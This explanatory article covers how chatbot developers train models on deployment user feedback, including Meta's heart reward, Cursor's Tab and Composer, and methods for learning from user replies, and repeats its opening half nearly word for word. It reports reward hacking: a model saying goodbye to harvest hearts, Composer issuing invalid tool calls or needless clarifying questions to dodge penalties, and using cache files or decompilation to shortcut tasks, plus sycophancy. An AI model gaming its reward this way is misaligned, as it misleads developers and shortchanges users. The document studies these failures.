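# Training Chatbots on User Feedback from Deployment, and How It Fails

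## How chatbot developers collect and use reactions from users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are networks that developers first train on huge amounts of text and then train further to behave as assistants. The companies behind them log conversations and how users react, such as by pressing a thumbs-up, asking for a different answer, pasting the code into a project or giving up. Developers can use those reactions to build the next version of the model, and Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have all published accounts of doing so.

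Chatbot developers collect two kinds of reactions from users. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as keeping an edit or leaving. A user signal is either kind of feedback, recorded in a deployed product. The literature doesn't always draw the line between them in the same place. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the heart emoji on Meta's assistant as implicit, but it is explicit by the definitions here because the user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

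Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. But every user gives some implicit feedback through their behaviour. Search engines have learned from clicks for decades, but a chatbot's answer often has nothing to click on, so chatbot developers have had to look for other behaviour.

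### The main signals

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate a single answer. According to OpenAI, a rating on ChatGPT can also allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even when the user has opted out. A rating may have little to do with the answer, because users sometimes press thumbs-up as a way of saying goodbye. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, studied the character chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and found that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.

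In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers to the same message and picks the one they prefer. ChatGPT has done this, and Google does it occasionally in AI Studio, its site for people building on its models. The choice records only which of the two answers the user preferred, and both could be wrong. The answers may also barely differ. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, reproduces a pair from an early version of ChatGPT that are so close in content that the choice between them is probably mostly noise.

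Users can regenerate an answer by pressing a button that asks the chatbot for another reply to the same message. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes work on the companion app Chai that counted every regenerated answer as a failure and every other answer as fine. But someone writing a story with a chatbot may regenerate an answer because they enjoyed it and want to see another version.

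Copying an answer suggests that the user has some use for it, which could be pasting it into a search engine to check whether it's true.

Developers of coding assistants can measure something closer to a result, because they can see whether the assistant's code stays in the file. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first tuned its assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that programmers accept, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. This is a better measure, but programmers can also keep code because they haven't read it closely yet.

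Users also complain about a response in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort these complaints into four types: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something missing. In one of their examples, a user asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. The chatbot may have needed to do that unprompted, or the user may have thought of it only after seeing the plot. Praise is just as hard to interpret. In one of the two conversation logs they examined, many of the requests that drew praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and the users were praising it to encourage it to comply.

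In both companion-style products, continuing the conversation counts as a good sign. Nie and colleagues record whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, while Irvine and colleagues label the last answer or last few answers of a conversation as failures and all the earlier ones as successes. This is reasonable for an app that people open to pass the time, but with a tax question, continuing could be a bad sign, because a satisfied user might leave after one answer while a stuck user sends ten more messages.

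Companies tend to care most about whether users return. Irvine and colleagues measure the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation, while Han and colleagues look at days 8 to 14. But people also return out of habit, or because their employer pays for only that chatbot. A return visit is also hard to attribute to any single answer, which makes it difficult to use for training.

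Reactions can also include mouse movements and gaze, which Chang and colleagues recorded from 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Using the text alone, a reward model (a predictor of people's judgements, explained below) correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised its accuracy to 64%.

### From judgements to behaviour

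Post-training turns a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant. Before post-training, a model given a question may well continue with more questions. Developers therefore start by collecting prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert estimates that an excellent starting point takes about a million prompts.

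After that, developers train the model on scores instead of examples. Recognising a good answer is much easier than writing one, so they collect judgements, traditionally from annotators, who are paid to judge or rewrite model answers under written guidelines. A training run produces more answers than annotators can judge, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts how a person would judge an answer, and use its score as the reward.

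The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. What the algorithm maximises is usually

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

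where β sets how strongly the developer holds the policy near its starting point. Without that penalty the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for ChatGPT, with several reward signals used at once for whether answers are correct, safe, and liked by users. The choice of signals and their weights shapes the resulting model, so it matters a great deal whether user reactions are included.

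### Two losses for a reward model

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, and training lowers it. Developers train most reward models with one of two losses, depending on the data.

For pairs of answers the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. The reward model gives answer A a score a and answer B a score b. Then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

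and the loss is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person in fact chose. Say a = 2 and b = 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, which had a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves b up and a down. Only the gap counts: scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same result.

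Most user signals don't come in pairs. A heart either appears on an answer or it doesn't. Here the reward model outputs a probability p that the signal will occur, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

with s = 1 if the signal occurred and s = 0 if not. Suppose the reward model predicts a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up comes, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22.

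The yes/no version is easy to apply because it works on any log. But if a developer labels every answer without a heart as 0, as Han and colleagues do, many liked answers get a 0, because most people who like an answer press nothing. Hearts can also be too rare to train on directly. When one message in a thousand gets a heart, a reward model that predicts 0.1% for every answer has a tiny average loss (about 0.008) but is useless for telling answers apart. Han and colleagues trained on a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%.

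Two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so if people are more generous on some topics, that adds equally to a and b and cancels, which doesn't happen in the yes/no loss. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed a good deal between, for instance, romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model trained with the yes/no loss can therefore predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the answer.

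### Four uses of the same log

The most direct thing to do with a user signal is to make it the reward. Training a model to raise observed or predicted user signals is direct optimisation. Han and colleagues did this with a weighted mix: 0.7 on a helpfulness score from annotators' choices, 0.3 on a safety score, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a heart. A developer can even skip the reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

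0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is over 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will stay quiet unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right.

A developer can instead use the signal to filter training examples. In rejection sampling, the developer generates many answers to each prompt (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), scores them, and trains the model on the best ones as if they were example answers. Nie and colleagues did this with a main score that came from annotators, alongside the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a further message. Filtering changes the model more gently than reinforcement learning does, because each round can only select from answers the model already produces. Irvine and colleagues used scores without retraining the chatbot. In one of their experiments, it drafted four answers and sent the user the one that scored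 highest.

The log is also a source of prompts. Here the user supplies the question and somebody else judges the answers. Nie and colleagues sampled conversations from live traffic, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had annotators compare possible replies. Fresh prompts turned out to matter. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the newest model's traffic, compared with prompts from earlier versions, raised the amount of engagement per active user by 10.6%. (Engagement is how often, how long or how many people use a product.)

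Finally, developers can use reactions to evaluate models. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions of the model and compares the two groups' average behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, while GitHub's measures include accepted and retained characters. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for one Copilot feature and puts the most promising through A/B tests. A company that keeps shipping the winners of such tests is selecting for users' reactions, though more slowly than if it trained on them directly. This still seems the least harmful use of reactions, since they never enter the training.

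## How chatbot developers collect and use reactions from users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train on huge amounts of text and then train further to behave as assistants. The companies that offer these chatbots log conversations and how users reacted, such as by pressing a thumbs-up, asking for a different answer, pasting the code into a project, or giving up. Developers can use those reactions to build the next version of the model, and Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have published accounts of doing so.

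Users' reactions can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as keeping an edit or leaving. A user signal is any feedback of either kind that a developer records in a deployed product. Papers don't always classify feedback this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the heart emoji on Meta's assistant as implicit, but it is explicit by the definitions here because the user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

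Few users give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Every user, however, gives some implicit feedback through their behaviour. Search engines have learned from clicks for decades, but a chatbot's answer often has nothing to click on, so chatbot developers have had to look for other behaviour.

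### The main signals

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate a single answer. According to OpenAI, rating an answer on ChatGPT can also release the whole conversation for training, even when the user has opted out. A rating may have little to do with the answer, though, because users sometimes press thumbs-up just to say goodbye. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, found that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.

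For a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same message and asks which one the user prefers. OpenAI has done this in ChatGPT, and Google does it occasionally in AI Studio, its site for people building on its models. The choice records only a preference between those two answers, and both could be wrong. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* reproduces a pair from an earlier version of ChatGPT in which the answers are so similar in content that the choice is probably mostly noise.

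Users can regenerate an answer by pressing a button that asks for another answer to the same message. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) treated every regeneration on the companion app Chai as a sign that the answer had failed, and any answer that nobody regenerated as fine. But someone writing a story with a chatbot may press the button because they enjoyed the first version and might enjoy another.

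Copying an answer suggests that the user has some use for it, but they could be pasting it into a search engine to check whether it's true.

Developers of coding assistants can measure something closer to an outcome, because they can see whether suggested code stays in the file. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first tuned its assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that programmers accept, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. This is a better measure, but code can also stay in the file because nobody has read it closely yet.

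Users also give feedback by complaining in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these complaints into four types: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something missing. In one example, a user asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. The chatbot may have been wrong to leave the label out, or the user may have thought of it only after seeing the plot. Praise is just as hard to interpret. In one of the two chat logs the paper examined, many of the requests that drew praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and the users were praising it to encourage it to comply.

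Meta and Chai both treat a continued conversation as a good sign. Nie and colleagues record whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, and Irvine and colleagues label the last answer or last few answers of a conversation as failures and all the earlier ones as successes. This is reasonable for an app that people open to pass the time, but it could be backwards for a tax question, because a satisfied user leaves after one answer and a user who sends ten more messages is stuck.

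What companies often want most is for users to return to the product. Irvine and colleagues measure the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation, while Han and colleagues look at days 8 to 14. But people also return out of habit, or because their employer pays for only this chatbot. Return visits are also awkward to train on because they are hard to attribute to any single answer.

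Mouse movements and gaze can also help predict which answers users prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded both from 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Using the text alone, a trained predictor correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised its accuracy to 64%.

### From judgements to behaviour

Post-training turns a model fitted to text into an assistant. Before post-training, the model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers first collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point.

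After training a chatbot on example answers, developers train it on scores. Recognising a good answer is much easier than writing one, so developers collect judgements, traditionally from annotators, who are paid to judge or rewrite model answers under written guidelines. A training run produces more answers than annotators can judge, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how a person would judge an answer, and use its score as the reward.

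The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. What the algorithm maximises is usually

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

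where β sets how strongly the developer holds the policy near its starting point. Without that penalty the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for ChatGPT, with a reward based on whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. The choice of these signals and their weights shapes the resulting model, so it matters whether user reactions are included.

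### Two losses for a reward model

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, and training lowers it. Reward models usually use one of two losses, depending on the data.

For pairs of answers the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. The reward model gives answer A a score a and answer B a score b. Then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

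and the loss is −ln of the probability that this formula gave to the answer the person in fact chose. Say a = 2 and b = 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, which had a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves b up and a down. Only the gap counts: scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same result.

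Most user signals don't come in pairs. A heart either appears on an answer or it doesn't. Here the reward model outputs a probability p that the signal will occur, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

with s = 1 if the signal occurred and s = 0 if not. Suppose the reward model predicts a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up comes, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22.

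The yes/no version works on any log, but labeling every answer without a heart as 0, as Han and colleagues do, counts silence as a no, even though most people who like an answer press nothing. Rare hearts are also a problem. If only one message in a thousand gets a heart, a reward model that predicts 0.1% for every answer has a very low average loss (about 0.008) but can't tell answers apart. Han and colleagues trained on a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%.

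The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so if people are more generous on some topics, that adds equally to a and b and cancels, but it does not cancel in the yes/no loss. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed a good deal between, for instance, romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model trained with the yes/no loss can then predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the answer.

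### Four uses of the same log

The most direct thing to do with a user signal is to make it the reward. Training a model to raise observed or predicted user signals is direct optimisation. Han and colleagues did this with a weighted mix: 0.7 on a helpfulness score from annotators' choices, 0.3 on a safety score, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a heart. A developer can even skip the reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified example how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

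0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is over 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will show nothing when the odds are worse than one in four.

A developer can instead use the signal to filter training examples, a method called rejection sampling. The developer generates many answers to each prompt (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), scores them, and trains the model on the best as if they were example answers. Nie and colleagues used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a further message this way, alongside a main score from annotators. Filtering pushes the model toward high-scoring answers less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because each round can only select from answers the model already produces. Irvine and colleagues used the signal without retraining the chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbot drafted four answers and sent the user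 the one that scored highest.

The log is also a source of prompts. Here the user supplies the question and somebody else judges the answers. Nie and colleagues sampled conversations from live traffic, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had annotators compare possible replies. Fresh prompts turned out to matter. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the newest model's traffic, compared with prompts from earlier versions, raised the amount of engagement per active user by 10.6%. (Engagement is how often, how long or how many people use a product.)

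Finally, developers can use reactions to compare versions of a model. In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to two versions and compares how the two groups behave on average. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, while GitHub looks at accepted and retained characters, among many other measures. A company that keeps shipping the winners of such tests is selecting for models that get good reactions, though more slowly than if it trained on them. GitHub, for example, trains dozens of candidates a month for one Copilot feature and puts the most promising through A/B tests. This still seems the most innocent use of reactions, since none of them enter the training.

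### Periodic retraining and continuous updating

Developers differ widely in how quickly they use feedback to update their chatbots. Under periodic retraining, a developer gathers data for weeks or months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after May 2024. Meta's character chatbots went through eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025.

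*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor repeatedly updates its coding agent, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, runs a set of tests, and deploys the new version. Each round takes about five hours for Composer and two hours or less for the company's edit-suggestion model.

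Cursor hurries to put each new model in front of users because the usual reinforcement learning formula gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve a model only from that model's own output. Such data is called on-policy, while data from a different or earlier model is off-policy. After an update, the old reactions concern answers that the new model might never write, so Cursor needs reactions to the new model's own answers.

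Faster updates leave developers less time to check each one. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers rarely change a deployed agent's weights, partly because every update requires a new round of safety evaluation. The paper proposes storing lessons in an external memory instead. Other researchers want to update the weights of each person's own assistant. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does this during use, from corrections and repeated questions, while *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) waits until the user is idle. *Sleep-Time Training* has been tested only in a four-day trial with a synthetic user, so it is still some way from being a product.

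People disagree about which of these uses are justified. Some argue that developers should train directly on what users do, because annotators working from guidelines represent users poorly. Others consider user reactions good evidence of where a model fails and which version works better, but think the reward should come from other signals. A third group argues that rewarding approval teaches a model to manipulate the people who give it. That concern became much less hypothetical in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

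## The case for training directly on what users do

The argument for direct optimisation starts from a complaint about annotators. Han and colleagues at Meta point out that annotators judge answers by rules researchers wrote, while users have their own goals and may care about quite different things. For example, a user with a leaking boiler will soon find out whether the advice worked, while an annotator comparing two answers has no leaking boiler to try them on. On this view, training on annotators' choices produces a model that suits annotators, so developers should learn from users instead.

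There is some evidence that written guidelines would struggle to capture what users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 users in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers that a beginner could follow. A guideline favouring either length would be wrong for at least a third of these users. But training on a single reward averaged over all users would have the same problem, so this is mostly an argument for adapting answers to each person.

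User data is also plentiful and current. Its volume grows with use rather than with an annotation budget, and it covers whatever people started asking about this week. Jin and colleagues found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share with feedback was 83%. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, object that developers leave nearly all such experience unused, although in their own experiments models learned two text-based games without human users.

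Chai Research was early to try this idea. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues tested a series of reward models in the company's companion app, using each one to choose which drafted reply to send. They compared the average conversation length under each model with a control group's over at least twelve hours. If a model beat the previous best, they then tested its effect on retention, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The best system lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, which are large effects for a method that didn't change the chatbot's weights. The results show that a developer can increase engagement by selecting replies for it, but they don't show that users benefited more from the app.

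### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and connected with long-term satisfaction. They chose the heart reaction partly because people who left hearts were more likely to still be using Meta's assistant in their second week, even after controlling for first-day usage. Thumbs-up was more weakly correlated with retention, and thumbs-down was negatively correlated with it. These are only correlations, since people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back. In that case, getting more hearts from other users would not improve retention.

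Han and colleagues took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced the output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that estimates the probability of a heart. The model takes as input up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response. Before using it as a reward, they ran it on answers from ten versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result shows only that the predictor works on models that haven't been trained to raise its score.

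The predictor had an obvious bias against justified refusals. It gave them low scores because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left the bias in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on all three rewards. The heart predictor scored answers to real users' messages, the safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the helpfulness reward scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. The weight on hearts was 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

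In the live test, where each version answered at least a million prompts, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without the heart reward, and the aggressive version received 28% more. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but were only slightly longer. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores also fell. The paper's introduction describes these results too favorably, as maintaining helpfulness and safety.

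The training also produced some reward hacking. Users tend to leave hearts as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive version. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. In one high-scoring response, the model answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

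If about 0.1% of messages normally get a heart, a 28% rise is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Those messages would contain about 200 extra goodbyes, and if a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, they would account for only 0.2 of the three. Most of the increase presumably came from something else, probably the warmer tone. The goodbyes were easy to catch because they were absurd, but it's much harder to tell whether the warmth was a real improvement or a subtler version of the same problem.

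Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights and stopping before the hacking becomes visible. This is sensible, but it depends on someone recognising the hacking. Their experiment is good evidence that training on a user signal raises that signal in a real product, but weak evidence that the assistant got better, since the other qualities they scored got worse.

### Rewarding silence in Cursor Tab

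Cursor's experience makes a stronger case. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on. Every suggestion shown therefore gets a reaction, whereas hearts are rare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an outside team's attempt to reproduce the system, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

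Cursor's example rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 put the threshold for showing a suggestion at a 25% chance of acceptance. More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection costs b, showing a suggestion pays when

p × a > (1 − p) × b, which means p > b / (a + b)

Making a and b equal would raise the threshold to 50%. So although users decide which suggestions are good, Cursor decides how much an unwanted one should count against the model. Training then teaches the model when to show a suggestion, without a separate filter. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, so the model becomes more likely to show suggestions like it. At a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so the model becomes more likely to stay silent.

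Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model would show 79, and programmers would accept about 38% of them, or 30 again. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers would benefit by getting as many useful suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. But the model could produce the same results just by learning to hold back 21 suggestions that nobody wanted, so these figures aren't evidence that the suggestions themselves improved.

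Changes to the editor can achieve some of this too. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Code | AI and VS Code teams, programmers using the same model dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing ones they had already ignored.

Few outsiders can check Cursor's results, because few have enough users. RLinf built the whole feedback loop, including an editor plugin that reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But it didn't have enough real traffic, so it used another language model to score the code. A small model's average score on held-out problems rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, passing that of a model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. The gain is impressive evidence for the training method, but it doesn't show how good users' reactions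 are as a training signal.

### Composer's updates and its reward hacks

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job than Tab because it reads files, runs commands and makes edits over many steps while a person directs it. Developers normally train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these environments can easily simulate the computer but not the person, and that using real sessions removes the need to simulate either. The five-hour cycle keeps the data close to on-policy, and they expect older data to make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

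In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. Still, it is encouraging that users kept more edits as well as complaining less, because a model that had only become better at soothing users might draw fewer complaints, but there is no reason more of its code would stay in the codebase.

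Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer must issue in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a failed task that contained one did not lower the reward. Training then made invalid calls more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

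In the other hack, Composer began asking users to clarify their requests instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward set no point at which asking became worse than editing, and without a fix the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

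Both hacks depend on the same reward calculation that makes Tab work. Tab gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion, which is what Cursor wants when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. Composer learned to get the equivalent of zero on difficult tasks, where the user wanted an attempt. A reward based on users' reactions to the model's work also has to assign a value to not doing the work, and users' behaviour doesn't determine that value.

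Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with because real users notice when their problem isn't solved. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but designing such a reward is hard. Users can expose a hack that gets in their way, such as needless questions, but they are much less likely to expose one they enjoy or can't see.

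Reward hacking isn't specific to training on user data, though. GitHub found that an early version of its Copilot training produced code with too many comments, because the reward favoured longer completions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cases from synthetic tasks, which involved no users. In one, Composer was supposed to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase, but it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file instead. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

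### Learning from what users write back

A reply such as "shorter, and leave out the history" shows what was wrong with an answer, whereas a rejection shows only that something was wrong. Jin and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, turn such replies into training data in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. When a user asks for a correction, a language model rewrites the original answer to follow the request, and the two versions form a training pair with the rewrite marked as preferred.

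They train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model for this step. It puts the two answers into the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score of an answer is

β × ln(its probability under the model in training / its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model)

so the loss falls as the model makes the rewrite more probable, and the original less so, than they were at the start. The model also sees a short summary of that user's past preferences, and so can learn that one person likes statistics and another likes analogies.

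For requests that drew no useful reply, the model generates 64 answers, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. In these cases, users supply the question and a history but don't judge the answer.

The researchers applied both methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers on held-out WildChat conversations with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without seeing the user's reply, so most of the improvement came from training on users' questions. The replies added 5.7 points, and only half a point on AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions.

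Ten participants each judged 50 answers and preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. The paper also reports that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. They pointed out mistakes that human annotators had already marked in maths solutions, so the judgement still came from annotators.

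Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, along with other low-quality examples. In a separate comparison, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it. Some user replies are harmful, and some contradict the user's earlier request. The results support learning from users when the examples are filtered first, rather than training on raw reactions.

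Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply more directly, with no rewrite and no reward model. Their method is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to match its own output under better conditions. After the user replies, they put the reply into the model's prompt and run the model over its earlier answer again. For every token of that answer, they calculate

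ln(probability with the reply in view / probability without it)

and training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted one word. With the complaint in view, "YES" is still a good start but the words after it are not. If the comma's probability fell from 50% to 5%, say, its value would be ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The model would learn to stop earlier without being pushed away from the correct answer.

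This also gives the method some protection against irrelevant replies. If the model has just drafted an email and the user's next message is "What is 27 × 4?", that message hardly changes the probability of anything in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it made small gains on every other main test. Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, but by only 1.4 points, and its maths and coding score fell a little.

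The method adapts to individuals much faster. When simulated users wanted concise, casual answers, judges preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one.

That speed is only good if the user's reply is a good guide. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the hidden reward of whichever user is in the conversation, and they warn that it cannot tell benign from adversarial feedback. An honest mistake could also do damage. If a user insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to back down when challenged, the procedure would train the model to give a false answer before anyone objects.

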